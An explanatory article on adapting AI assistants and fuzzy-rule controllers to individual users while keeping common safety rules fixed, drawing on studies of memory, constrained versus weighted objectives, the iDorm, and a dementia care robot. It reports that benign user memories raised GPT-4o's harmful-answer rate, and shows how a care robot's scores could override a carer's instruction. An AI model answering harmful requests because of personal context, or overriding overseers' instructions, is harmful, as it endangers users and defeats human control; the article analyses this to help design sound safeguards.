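# Adapting AI assistants to individual users while keeping common safety rules fixed

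## What does it mean to adapt an assistant to one user and keep its safety rules fixed?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person, usually in ordinary language. One system typically serves very many people, and developers increasingly let it behave differently for each of them. User adaptation is any change in an assistant's behaviour that comes from one user's settings, history or data. Kumari's *AI memory explained* lists a preferred writing style, recurring tasks and favourite restaurants among the details current assistants can keep between conversations. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* adds dietary restrictions and unfinished projects.

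Common safety rules are those a developer wants to apply to every user, whatever the assistant has learned about that user. An assistant may learn that one person likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, but it should not help either of them build a bomb. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed a three-tier policy based on this idea. The top tier restricts content that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist material, and the company supplying the model must implement these restrictions. The second tier contains restrictions and requirements that this company, or a business building on its model, chooses for itself. The third contains the user's own preferences, and no tier may override a tier above it. Kirk and colleagues called such limits normative ambitions and said that whether anyone could implement them would depend on the technology.

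The technical problem of adapting a system to one user while keeping its safety rules fixed is older than language models. Engineers faced it in fuzzy rule systems that learned an occupant's habits alongside pre-programmed safety behaviours. It is harder in today's assistants because the boundary between what adapts and what stays fixed is less clear.

### The parts of an adapted assistant

Suppose Ruth uses an assistant every day. Over some months it learns that she prefers short, dry replies, doesn't eat meat, wants to lose weight, runs before work, and cooks for her housemates on Sundays. One evening she asks how to make a housemate seriously ill by secretly putting something in his food. The assistant should refuse, as it should if anyone else asked.

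Ruth's assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text. They then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or judgements, which changes the weights again. This second step is called fine-tuning. Much of an assistant's safety behaviour comes from fine-tuning, including its refusals, which are answers that decline to give harmful help a user has asked for.

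Developers can also steer a model with a system prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. A system prompt is standing instructions that the company running the assistant places before the conversation. It might set the assistant's manner, limit it to certain subjects or repeat a safety rule. The model processes the system prompt as text, together with the user's messages.

An adapted assistant then has three parts. One is the general model, which is the same for all users; in older systems a general rule base had this role. Another is the part that changes with the user. In their survey, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, write a personalised answer as

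$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(x, U, M),$$

where $x$ is the user's request, $U$ a compact profile and $M$ the memory of past conversations. For Ruth, $U$ might record "vegetarian, short replies", while $M$ supplies a note about the Sunday dinners when it seems relevant. As Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, explains, such memories sit in external files and not in the model itself. Other methods do change weights, for instance by training a small per-user adapter on Ruth's data.

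The remaining part is the common rules, which are the hardest to locate. They are written in public documents such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* and the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The rules take effect through several layers, rather than by the assistant looking up a paragraph and obeying it as a conventional program executes a line of code. In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) list these layers as the base model, the later training that aligns it, system prompts and moderation tools.

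The equation above has no separate term for the common rules. To the extent that training has instilled them, they are inside the function $\mathrm{LLM}$, in the same weights that process Ruth's profile and memories. A developer can therefore forbid anyone to edit the rules without separating the rules from the personal data.

### Three senses of "intact"

A developer who says that adaptation leaves the common rules intact may mean that the rules themselves are unchanged, with the same written policy, system prompt and weights as before. The developer may also mean that the assistant's behaviour is unchanged, so that it responds to the same harmful request in the same way with or without information about the user. Or the developer may mean that the user is as safe from harm as she was before the assistant adapted to her.

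An engineer can easily verify that the rules are unchanged by comparing two files. When an assistant adapts only through memory, its weights also stay the same. This guarantees little about its behaviour, because the model now receives different input. If it receives Ruth's question about her housemate's food along with notes on recipes, allergies and Sunday cooking, it can mistake the question for one about food safety.

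Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* by giving the same models harmful requests from published safety tests, with and without memories of ordinary, harmless conversations. They used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. An assistant's harmful-answer rate, which papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully. Guo and colleagues compared the rate with memories to the rate for the stateless baseline, which is the same assistant tested with no information about the user. They kept the wording of the general instructions the same in both conditions so that a difference in the rate would reflect the memories.

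For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rate was 14.5% without memory and between 24.5% and 29.3% with five different memory systems. The rules and weights were unchanged, and none of the memories was false or planted. Guo and colleagues call the mechanism intent legitimation, in which true, harmless facts about the user seem to explain a harmful request, so the model treats the request as innocent. The gap may be larger or smaller in newer models, but the result shows that leaving a model unchanged doesn't guarantee it will refuse as it did before.

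Comparing an adapted assistant with the stateless baseline isolates the effect of adaptation, but it does not show that the assistant was safe to begin with. In this experiment, the baseline assistant answered 14.5% of harmful test requests, so an assistant whose behaviour did not change after adapting would still answer about one in seven.

Personalization can make an assistant less safe for a user even if it still refuses everything it refused before. Suppose that Ruth's assistant still refuses the poisoning question and every similar one. It has also learned that she wants to lose weight and dislikes warnings, so when she asks for a meal plan, it cuts the calories further than it would for a stranger and leaves out the usual caution. If Ruth once had an eating disorder, the plan may seriously harm her. A test made up of requests for poisons and weapons would not detect this change.

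Luo and colleagues give the example of guidance on medication doses, which can be appropriate for one person and harmful to another with a different background. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on conversational systems that recommend things such as films and food, traces the failure to account for such differences to existing training and test methods, which define safety for a whole population and block the same content for everyone. Adaptation can also create a danger that an assistant with no memory would not pose. Hindustan Times describes a user who mentions training for a marathon, later tears a knee ligament and never tells the chatbot. Because the chatbot remembers the training, its fitness suggestions still assume the user is highly active.

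The senses can also differ in the opposite direction, when a change in behaviour makes people safer. In an example from Anthropic's document, a person asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, how to whittle a knife. Claude should explain, unless the person adds that the knife is for killing their sister. In that case it should refuse, and it may stay warier for the rest of the conversation. By the same logic, if Ruth had earlier said that she wanted to hurt her housemate, her assistant would do well to decline some questions that it answers for everybody else.

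So it is reasonable to expect an assistant to behave identically for all users when a request is one it ought to refuse from anyone, and the common rules exist mainly for such requests. That standard is wrong when the danger of a request depends on who is asking and why.

### A constraint, or one more preference to weigh

The aim can be put in one sentence: choose the answer that best suits user $u$, subject to the common rules being met for every $u$. In symbols, let $V_u(x,y)$ measure how well answer $y$ to request $x$ suits that user, and let $A(x)$ be the set of answers that the common rules allow. The assistant should give

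$$y_u^*(x) = \arg\max_{y \in A(x)} V_u(x,y) \quad \text{for every user } u.$$

Only the function $V$ depends on the user $u$; the set $A$ is the same for everyone. What the assistant learns about Ruth may change how it ranks the permitted answers, but it cannot add an answer to the set. When she asks for a dinner recipe, $A(x)$ is enormous and her tastes almost entirely determine the answer. When she asks about poisoning, $A(x)$ contains little besides refusals and attempts to talk her out of it, though the assistant can still be as short and dry as she likes. A developer who also wanted to protect Ruth from unsuitable meal plans could intersect $A(x)$ with a second set, containing only answers that meet her personal limits, which could only narrow her choices.

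Anthropic describes a small group of its rules for Claude, the hard constraints, as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". Claude does not weigh them against other considerations. Anthropic also notes that refusing is always compatible with these constraints, so Claude always has at least one action they permit.

The alternative is to treat safety as one more thing to value. The assistant gives each answer a safety score $S(x,y)$ and maximises a weighted sum,

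$$(1-w)\,V_u(x,y) + w\,S(x,y),$$

with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. This looks like a milder version of the same idea, but it allows a strong enough preference to buy a less safe answer. Take $w = 0.7$, invented scores between 0 and 1, and two users who send the same harmful request.

| Answer | Safety score | Suits Ruth | Suits another user | Total for Ruth | Total for the other user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
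| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Partly harmful help | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The assistant refuses the other user but gives Ruth the partly harmful help, because it has learned that this kind of answer suits her especially well. The safety score and its weight are the same for both users, yet the rule no longer protects them equally. Raising $w$ to 0.8 would make the assistant refuse Ruth in this case, but an answer with a safety score of 0.8 that suited her perfectly would then score 0.84 overall, above the refusal's 0.82. A constraint that admits only answers with a safety score of at least 0.9 excludes both of these answers for every user.

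The two approaches coincide when the penalty is large enough. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) model what each person wants as a personal reward plus a shared penalty of $-K$ for anything unsafe. They prove that if $K$ is more than $2L$ times the largest personal reward available at any single step, where $L$ is the number of steps, every user ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. But a developer seldom knows the true penalty and has to estimate it from people's choices, which also reflect their personal tastes.

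Lin and Brown tested the consequences of this in six simulated control tasks, such as running at a target speed while staying out of forbidden areas. They learned a single reward from the preferences of simulated users and added it, with a weight, to the reward for a new task. When the learned reward had a weight of 0.1, the agent did the task well but committed many safety violations. With a weight of 0.9, it was safe. But when one type of user had supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward, which was supposed to capture what users shared, absorbed that group's preferences, and the agent scored well only on tasks that matched them.

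Their alternative restricts the agent to behaviours learned from the users' preferences and lets it pursue the new task freely within those limits. On average, the restricted agent committed 2 to 3% as many violations as an agent that pursued only the task, and kept 92 to 93% of the task performance of a reference agent with access to the true safety signal. Weighting the two rewards equally gave 5% as many violations and 82% of the performance. In a very small language test, with one query and three kinds of answer, a weight of 0.25 left the safety cost at 0.22, compared with 0.24 for an agent with no safety term. Restricting the agent reduced the safety cost to zero, but the task score was 0.75 instead of 0.94.

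These results are good evidence that a weighted sum is fragile, but weaker evidence about real assistants, because the simulated users agreed on safety by design and Lin and Brown found more violations once they added errors to the preference data. Restricting the choice to permitted behaviours also helps only to the extent that those behaviours are safe.

Zhang and colleagues use a weight that balances usefulness against safety to choose among system prompts for a fixed model. They let product policy, regional regulation or a child-safe mode determine the weight. This suits matters on which reasonable deployments differ, but it is a poor way to apply a common safety rule, because shifting the weight fully towards usefulness can leave the rule with almost no effect.

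Putting the constraint into the training objective does not ensure that it holds for every user either. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, gives the standard formulation, which maximises the reward for good answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, subject to a safety condition. If that condition applies only on average, the assistant can meet it and still fail one group of users badly. Whatever the formula, training makes refusal likely but does not guarantee it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because models sometimes generalise from it in unintended ways.

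Developers also disagree about how much belongs in $A(x)$. OpenAI's hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, cover behaviour that could contribute to direct physical harm, and Ruth's poisoning question plausibly falls under them. Anthropic lists only seven hard constraints, including one against helping with weapons capable of mass casualties, and none covers a plan to sicken one housemate. Claude should still refuse her, but it has to reach that refusal by weighing harms and benefits, as it does for most of its answers, and the information it has about Ruth is part of that weighing.

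## How can a fuzzy rule base learn one person's habits without rewriting its safety rules?

A fuzzy rule is an IF-THEN rule whose conditions can hold to a degree between 0 and 1, and a rule base is the set of such rules from which a system computes its output. Engineers use rule bases to control heaters, lamps and robots. In the early 2000s, some of them built systems that generated part of the rule base from the behavior of one occupant of a room. The rules were short enough for a person to read, and the designers could keep the safety rules in a separate rule base that the learning method did not edit. This separates learned habits from safety rules much more cleanly than a language model does. But both sets of rules may control the same device, such as a room's only heater, so the system must still combine what it has learned with what the safety rules require, and the method it uses matters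 a good deal.

### How fuzzy rules produce an output

Suppose a room has a thermometer and a heater that runs at any level from 0 to 100. A simple thermostat would switch the heater on below some temperature and off above it. A fuzzy system instead describes the temperature with overlapping words. For example, "low" might apply fully up to 15 degrees and fade to nothing at 20, while "normal" begins at 15 degrees and applies fully at 20. At 17 degrees, the room is then 0.6 "low" and 0.4 "normal". Engineers call the curves that give these values membership functions.

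The rule base has two rules:

- IF the temperature is low THEN set the heater to 80.
- IF the temperature is normal THEN set the heater to 20.

At 17 degrees both rules apply in part. A rule's firing strength is the degree to which its conditions hold at a given moment, here 0.6 for the "low" rule and 0.4 for the "normal" rule. If a rule has several conditions, the system multiplies their degrees. For example, if the "low" rule also required darkness outside and the evening was 0.5 "dark", its firing strength would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

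Doctor, Hagras and Callaghan (2005), in *An Intelligent Fuzzy Agent Approach for Realising Ambient Intelligence*, give a general formula for the output, which averages the rules' conclusions and weights each one by its firing strength:

$$y = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{M} s_l\, y_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} s_l}$$

Here $M$ is the number of rules, $y_l$ is the conclusion of rule $l$, and $s_l$ is its firing strength. In the example, the heater runs at (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 56. As the room warms to 19 degrees, the temperature becomes 0.2 "low" and 0.8 "normal", and the heater's output falls gradually to 32.

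Averaging gives smooth control but is a poor way to apply a safety rule. Suppose the same rule base also has a third rule that sets the heater to 0 when a sensor detects gas. During a leak at 17 degrees, this rule fires at full strength and the output is (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 0) / 2 = 28, so the heater keeps running at half its previous level.

### How the iDorm agent learned

*Creating an Ambient-Intelligence Environment Using Embedded Agents* (Hagras, Callaghan and colleagues, 2004) describes the iDorm, a student bedroom at the University of Essex with sensors and networks hidden above its ceiling and behind its walls. The room's agent, a program running on a small computer, read eleven inputs, including the time, the light and temperature indoors and out, whether the window was open and whether the occupant was on the bed or at the desk. It controlled nine devices: a heater, a cooler,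 six lamps and the blind. Each occupant carried an electronic key, which let the agent load the rules it had already learned about that person.

The agent first watched a new occupant without intervening (for 30 minutes in the experiments). Its designers assumed that people change a setting when they are dissatisfied with it. So whenever the occupant turned on a lamp or adjusted the heating, the agent recorded the state of the room and inferred a rule linking that state to the new setting.

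Half an hour covers few situations, so the agent compared the newcomer's rules with those it had stored from earlier occupants and borrowed the missing ones from the most similar person. *A Fuzzy Incremental Synchronous Learning Technique for Embedded-Agents Learning and Control* (Hagras, Colley and colleagues, 2002) lists the results for one student, in a simpler set-up that allowed only 54 rules. The agent ended with 15 rules for him. It had learned seven during the first phase and borrowed the other eight. Four of the borrowed rules needed correcting, partly because the earlier occupant disliked the dark and slept with the desk lamp on.

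The agent then took control of the room. When the occupant overrode it by changing a setting, it briefly went back to watching. It found every rule with a firing strength above zero in that situation and replaced their conclusions with the occupant's chosen setting. If no rule covered the situation, it could add one.

In 2002, Hagras and colleagues also gave the agent what they called learning inertia. It carried out a new command at once but added a new rule only after the command had recurred often enough to meet a threshold, which was set at three. This keeps the agent from learning a one-off action, such as turning the heater off to air the room after burning some toast. The agent can still learn an unsafe habit if the occupant repeats it. An occupant who turns off the heating every winter night to save money would meet the threshold within a week.

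The agent in the 2004 article generated or adjusted a rule whenever the occupant changed a setting, and the article mentions no waiting period. Doctor and colleagues, who developed a related method for the same room, treat learning inertia as an option. They also recommend keeping the old version of any rule the agent changes so that the agent can restore it later.

### Why the safety rules need their own rule base

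Suppose the occupant of the room in the first example switches the heater off at 17 degrees. Both rules are firing, so the agent replaces both conclusions, 80 and 20, with 0. At 19 degrees, where the heater used to run at 32, it now stays off. It also stays off at 5 degrees, where it used to run at 80, because the "low" rule covers every temperature below 15. The agent replaces a rule's conclusion completely, however weakly the rule is firing. At 19.5 degrees the "low" rule fires at only 0.1, but switching the heater off there would still set its conclusion to 0.

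The iDorm's rules had more conditions than these two, which limited how far a correction could spread. If the occupant turned the heater off on a warm evening with the window open, the rules for a morning with the window closed did not change. The correction still reached neighbouring temperatures on similar evenings. This is useful for comfort settings, since someone who dislikes the heater at 17 degrees probably dislikes it at 19 too and does not have to object twice.

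Overwriting every rule that fires is dangerous for frost protection. Suppose the rule base had contained a third rule that protected the water pipes by heating the room whenever its temperature was low. That rule would also have been firing at 17 degrees, so the agent would have overwritten it along with the others. An occupant who is at home can turn the heater back on when the room gets too cold, and the agent will learn from that correction, but an occupant who is away for a week in January can't make the correction.

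The limited memory of the agent's computer is another reason to keep the safety rules separate. When its space for 450 rules ran out, a component that Hagras and colleagues named the Rule Assassin kept the most frequently used rules and removed others, although the designers could have it save the removed rules to an external disk. Removing rarely used rules makes sense for lamps and blinds, but a good fire safety rule may go unused for ten years, so it would be among the first to be removed.

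A separate safety rule base also needs its own fixed membership functions, which define what words like "low" mean. The method of Doctor and colleagues learns both the membership functions and the rules from three days of data on how the occupant sets the room. It might place "low" around 12 degrees for someone who likes a cold bedroom and around 19 for someone who likes a warm one. If a safety rule used the same learned word, it would take effect at different temperatures for the two occupants, even if its text stayed the same.

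Hagras and colleagues divided the agent's rules into several rule bases, which they called behaviours, and only the comfort behaviour learned from the occupant. The designers programmed three others in advance. A safety behaviour kept room conditions at a safe level. An emergency behaviour responded to events such as a fire alarm, for instance by opening the emergency doors and switching off the main heating and lighting. An economy behaviour turned heating and lighting down to a sensible minimum when nobody was in the room.

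They fixed these behaviours because an agent cannot easily learn them, and gave the example of the temperature at which water pipes freeze. An occupant shows the agent a preferred temperature several times a day, but to learn about frost from occupants, the agent would have to let the pipes freeze and wait for someone to complain.

### Combining comfort with safety

Several behaviours may send different commands to the same device at the same time. In the iDorm, a co-ordinator, itself a fuzzy controller, combined them. The 2002 paper by Hagras and colleagues gives the formula:

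$$C = \frac{\sum_i BW_i\, C_i}{\sum_i BW_i}$$

$C_i$ is the command of behaviour $i$, such as comfort or safety, and $BW_i$ is the weight of that behaviour. This is the same kind of average as before, applied to whole rule bases instead of single rules.

On a freezing night, the comfort behaviour may have learned to set the heater to 0, while the safety behaviour would set it to 60 to protect the pipes. With equal weights, the heater runs at 30. With weights of 0.1 for comfort and 0.9 for safety, it runs at 54, and it reaches 60 only if comfort has no weight. If the room is also empty and the economy behaviour would set the heater to 10, equal weights for all three bring it down to about 23. The pipes may freeze even though no part of the program has changed the frost rule.

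An override avoids this. An override is a rule that replaces or blocks the adapted output instead of being averaged with it. In this case, it could be a minimum that applies while the pipes are in danger:

$$C = \max(C_{\text{comfort}},\ 60)$$

The safety rule is a constraint in the sense described earlier, because it permits only heater settings of 60 and above. If the occupant's habits call for 0, the heater runs at 60, and if they call for 80, it runs at 80. Averaging the two rules with equal weights would lower that 80 to 70 with no safety benefit. A guard that blocks a language model's answer works similarly, though recognising a harmful answer is much harder than reading a thermometer. The minimum can vary between people because fuzzy norms can include exceptions, such as a warmer room for a frail occupant.

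The iDorm's co-ordinator calculated its weights from the situation, so a designer could have made it work like an override by programming it to give comfort a weight of zero near freezing point. The result would still depend on how gradually the weights changed. Suppose that at 3 degrees the room is 0.7 "freezing", and the co-ordinator gives safety a weight of 0.7 and comfort the remaining 0.3. The heater then runs at 42, although the safety behaviour requires 60.

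The weights can also change through learning, since both iDorm papers say that the agent can learn the co-ordination parameters, which determine how it combines the behaviours. Neither paper explains what would stop it from learning to give safety less weight. For example, an occupant might sleep with the window open and object whenever frost protection turns on the heater. If the agent learned its weights from these objections, the weight for safety might fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and the heater would run at 30 instead of 54, even though the safety rule base had not changed.

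Hagras and colleagues describe the safety, emergency and economy behaviours as "fixed but adjustable" without saying who may adjust them or by how much. Some adjustment is necessary, because pipes in an outside wall freeze sooner than pipes in the middle of a building. An installer could set the frost protection limit once, but if the occupant can change it too, it becomes another preference instead of a fixed safety rule.

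These weak points matter because the designers intended the agent to obey. In 2002, Hagras and colleagues stated as an axiom that "the user is king", meaning that the agent always carries out the user's instruction, and they gave no exception. In the 2004 article they repeated the axiom and added "unless safety is compromised". Under the amended axiom, safety overrides the instruction and does not merely influence it. But in the article the co-ordinator still combines the behaviours' preferences into a collective one, and the article describes no check for whether an instruction compromises safety. In its diagram of an occupant turning on a lamp, the agent receives the request, records the state of the room and sends the command. This is reasonable for a lamp, but the diagram has no step at which the agent could refuse.

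In the iDorm's longest reported test, one person lived in the room for five and a half days and used a handheld computer to change anything unsatisfactory. The agent began with no rules. It learned 128 in the first nine hours and 280 in total, out of a possible 62,208. The number rose sharply again between hours 60 and 72, when the occupant took up new activities, but the agent added no rules in the last two days. The test does not show how the safety behaviour performed.

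Hagras and colleagues used the falling rate of new rules as a measure of success, reasoning that a satisfied occupant intervenes less. They also compared the learned rules with the occupant's journal of decisions to check that the agent had learned what the occupant intended. These results are fair evidence that a few hundred rules can capture one person's habits in one room, although an occupant may also stop intervening out of resignation. The article reports no case where the safety behaviour had to oppose a learned habit or a direct command, so the experiment does not show whether the occupant's preferences could have weakened frost protection.

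### Learning towards a fixed standard

A rule base can also learn from a reference model instead of the user's objections. In fuzzy model reference learning control, developed by the control engineers Layne and Passino, the designer writes a model of how the controlled system should behave, and the program changes the rules until the real system behaves that way.

Ghorbani Lohesara (2020) explains the method in *An Intelligent Assistive System Based on Augmented Reality and Internet of Things*, which designs a home assistant for people with early Alzheimer's disease. Learning changes only the conclusions of the rules, while their conditions and the membership functions of the inputs stay as the designer set them. The program compares the real system's behaviour with the reference model's. If they differ, a component called the fuzzy inverse model calculates the change in command that would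 remove the difference. The knowledge-base modifier then adjusts the rules to produce the changed command.

In the heater example, suppose the room should have reached 19 degrees by now according to the reference model, but it is still at 17 with the heater at 56. The inverse model might estimate that the heater should be running 10 points higher. In a simple version of the method, the modifier adds 10 to the conclusions of the rules that were firing, raising them to 90 and 30. At 17 degrees, the heater now runs at 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66.

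This method has a safety advantage over the iDorm's because it measures error against a reference model instead of the user's habits. If the reference model includes a minimum temperature and an occupant switches the heater off every night, the program will treat the resulting cold as an error and raise the heating. The method still can't guarantee safety at any given moment, because it changes a rule only after the room has departed from the reference. That delay may be acceptable for a slightly cold bedroom, but not for a gas alarm, which has to work the first time.

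A reference model is also harder to write for a person than for a heater. Ghorbani Lohesara's system tracks the patient's position, reads sensors for gas, flames, rain, temperature and humidity, and sends pictures or spoken messages to a phone or smart glasses. It can remind a patient to take an umbrella when it is raining and the patient is at the door. She treats the distance between the patient and an object as an error signal, but a person's distance from a refrigerator, for example, has no correct value the way a room's temperature roughly does.

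The system does not clearly separate common rules from personal ones. A table in the thesis lists eight example rules and marks none of them as common to all users or exempt from change. Six are listed as "not specific" for the user's location, which means they apply in any room, not that they apply to every patient. These six include the alert for gas from a stove, reminders about medicine and meals, and a rule that launches a game in the evening. Carers can add, remove and update rules to suit a patient's way of life.

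Ghorbani Lohesara does draw the distinction elsewhere, recommending that users be able to override the automatic control of lighting and heating but that the detection of flames and fire be fully automatic. But the system also has a setting that depends on the patient's score in a memory game. A high score turns off reminders and can turn off some of the sensors, and in one of her comparisons the number of active devices fell from 22 to 14. Fewer reminders may well suit a patient who is coping. To make sure the fire sensor always stays on, a designer would have to prevent both the game score and the carer's edits from affecting it.

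Averaging could make this system speak the wrong message. Each spoken message has a number, and the thesis specifies a centre-of-gravity method for combining the conclusions of the firing rules into one whole number. When two rules fire equally strongly, the method in effect averages their conclusions. In one list of rules, a flame triggers message 7 and the arrival of evening triggers message 5. If the method were applied literally, the system would respond to a fire in the evening with message 6, which is meant for a patient standing in front of a particular household object. The thesis does not report such a collision, and a programmer could easily prevent it by letting the fire message override all others. Ghorbani Lohesara's experiments concerned response times, positions and whether the right rule fired, and she left trials with Alzheimer's patients for future work.

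### A care robot that evolves its rules

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2022) go further than the iDorm's designers in *Evolving Fuzzy logic Systems for creative personalized Socially Assistive Robots*, letting a program rewrite an entire rule base between sessions. Their system, EFS4SAR, chooses activities, such as a walk or a game of noughts and crosses, for a robot to suggest to one person with dementia. It is meant to find activities the patient responds well to without repeatedly suggesting the same one.

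The system has two rule bases. One proposes activities, with rules such as "if the temperature is moderate and boredom is very high, take a long walk". A therapist or carer writes its first version from existing guidelines and knowledge of the patient. The other predicts how well an activity will go. It contains medical knowledge, the patient's preferences and the carer's instructions. In one of Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's examples, the carer's instruction is that the patient should not have long walks.

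Only the proposing rules evolve. The program encodes each of them as a string of zeros and ones, combines and randomly alters the strings to make new rules, and scores the results. This is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The best set of rules replaces the current one before the next session, so a guideline that the carer wrote as a proposing rule can disappear. The predicting rules remain as the carer wrote them, but they affect the robot's behaviour only through the score. For a proposing rule $r$, the score is

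$$F_r = c_r \cdot w \cdot \omega_r \cdot \frac{1}{\eta^{z}}$$

The credit $c_r$ reflects how well the rule has worked with this patient. The carer sets $w$, the weight for the activity's type of therapy. The prediction $\omega_r$ comes from the rule base that holds the carer's instructions. The last factor lowers the score of an activity that the robot has suggested $z$ times in recent sessions, and $\eta$ determines how steeply. In the main simulations $\eta$ was 10, so each recent repetition divided the score by ten.

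During a session, several of the surviving rules may fire and propose different activities. The robot suggests the activity with the highest product of predicted feedback, therapy weight and average credit. The carer's instruction is again one factor in the product, so a large enough value for another factor can outweigh it.

Suppose the carer has written that the patient should not take long walks, but has also recorded that the patient loves long walks in the sun, another of the paper's examples. On a sunny day both rules fire. If the first predicts a feedback of 1 out of 10 and the second predicts 9, their average is 5. If a game has a predicted feedback of 8, and both proposals have equal therapy weights and the starting credit of 1, the game beats the walk by 8 to 5.

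Suppose the robot has suggested a long walk once before, and the patient gave it the highest rating. After a session, the program raises a rule's credit in proportion to the patient's feedback and to the rule's share of the total firing strength. With the values used in the simulations, a single top rating for a rule that fired alone raises its credit from 1 to about 3.5. The long walk then scores almost 18 against the game's 8, so the robot suggests it despite the carer's instruction. The carer may have given that instruction because the patient has a weak heart, and enjoying the walk doesn't make it safer.

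The robot could suggest the first long walk even more easily. It picks the best proposal it has at that moment and requires no minimum score. If a long walk is the only proposal, the robot picks it, however badly the predicting rules rate it.

Carers do have something like an override, because they choose during set-up which categories of therapy the robot may use. In Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's illustration, a carer selects three out of five, excluding reminiscence therapy and cognitive behavioural therapy. The robot is not supposed to offer activities from an excluded category, even if the patient enjoys them. But this choice is coarse, because excluding exercise to prevent long walks would also rule out short walks, which might do the patient good.

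Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested the system on 200 simulated patients who varied in their tastes and tolerance for repetition. Each simulation ran for 4,000 interactions, and they repeated it five times. The average feedback was 8.17 out of 10, compared with 4.50 for a system that reshuffled its rules at random. The robot repeated an activity an average of 1.32 times in 14 suggestions, so it had learned what the patients liked without becoming monotonous.

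For these runs, the researchers left the predicting rule base empty and gave every type of therapy the same weight. They wanted to know whether the robot could learn from the patient's reactions alone, and it could. The simulations therefore included no instructions from a carer that the robot could follow or override.

They did test what happens when the feedback is wrong. When the program reversed one rating in five, so that a happy patient sometimes appeared unhappy, the average fell only slightly, to 7.95. When it reversed all of them, the average fell to 2.88, because the robot was learning to suggest what the patient disliked. The robot's designers point out that only extremely poor sensors would be wrong that often. A real patient's reactions could also mislead the robot, because people often enjoy things that are bad for them. To forbid only long walks, a carer would have to remove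 them from the list of proposals before the robot calculates any scores.

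## How are language-model assistants adapted to one user?

The iDorm agent stored the habits it learned as rules that its designers could print out and read. A language-model assistant can store the same kind of knowledge in a sentence of text, a short list of numbers or millions of extra weights. The form determines whether users can see what the assistant has learned about them and how much of the system stays the same for everyone.

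In the equation given earlier, $y = \mathrm{LLM}(x, U, M)$, Luo and colleagues define the profile $U$ and the memory $M$ as

$$U = f(S), \qquad M = g(H),$$

where $S$ is the information the system has about the user and $H$ is the record of past conversations. The procedures $f$ and $g$ turn this material into something the model can use. Instructions, profiles and memory change only $U$ and $M$, so the function $\mathrm{LLM}$ stays the same for every user. Other methods choose among the model's answers, alter its calculations as it writes or add weights to it.

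### Written instructions and profiles

Suppose Ruth types "I prefer short, dry replies" into her assistant's settings. The assistant stores this sentence as part of $U$. Whenever she asks something, a program joins the system prompt, the stored sentence and her question into one text, which the model uses to compute its answer. The model's weights don't change. If Ruth deletes the sentence, the program leaves it out of her next conversation.

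Many systems also write their own profile of the user. Luo and colleagues distinguish structured profiles, which store attributes in pairs such as "age: 30", from descriptions in ordinary language. A language model can produce such a description by summarising the user's history, but the summary may leave out a lot. For example, in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked a model to reduce each person's film-tagging history to the tag that person used most often.

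Researchers tested user profiles on LaMP, a public collection of tasks in which a model predicts what a particular person wrote or chose. Adding a profile raised accuracy from 65.9% to 75.6% when the task was to guess which of two papers a researcher would cite. But it increased the average error from 0.22 to 0.32 points when the task was to predict a reviewer's product rating out of five. The profile for that task listed the reviewer's usual scores, which may have led the model to rely less on the review itself.

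A profile can be a soft prompt, a list of numbers that takes the place of words in the model's input. A training program adjusts the numbers until the answers fit the user, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Ruth's taste for dry replies might then exist only as a few thousand numbers, which she could delete but couldn't read to check for mistakes.

### Memory

A profile is short enough to include with every request, but a year of conversations is usually too long. A memory system therefore keeps $M$ outside the model and adds to each request only the parts that seem relevant.

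To create memories, a program, often a language model, first picks out facts worth keeping from a conversation, such as "Ruth cooks for her housemates on Sundays". Older systems added each new fact to a list. Newer ones try to resolve conflicts between old and new facts, as Luo and colleagues describe. If Ruth is recorded as a vegetarian but starts eating fish, the memory software Mem0 can add an entry, update the old one or delete it. Zep, a similar product, tracks how facts change over time, so it can mark "vegetarian" as no longer true.

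Many of these systems keep the original conversations and revise only the preferences derived from them, so that someone can check where a preference came from. If a user deletes the preference "vegetarian", the original conversation may therefore remain, and the system could derive the preference from it again. Designers also tend to hide old memories from retrieval instead of erasing them, because a fact that rarely comes up, such as an allergy, can still be vital. MemoryBank, for example, lets memories fade along a curve modelled on human forgetting.

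When Ruth asks what to cook for six people on Sunday, the system scores each memory for relevance. One common method converts the question and every memory into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely the lists match. Suppose the note on Sunday dinners scores 0.8, "vegetarian" scores 0.6 and the note on her morning runs scores 0.1. If the system retrieves two memories, it adds the top two to the model's input as text, and the model answers much as if Ruth had typed them herself.

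Memories help much more when they are relevant to the request. In the film-tagging task, Tan and colleagues' model chose the person's tag 47.8% of the time without any history and 49.9% with a random item from the stored histories. Accuracy rose to 58.7% with one item selected for its similarity to the request, and to 62.2% with four. The selection method was simple, ranking past items mainly by the words they shared with the request.

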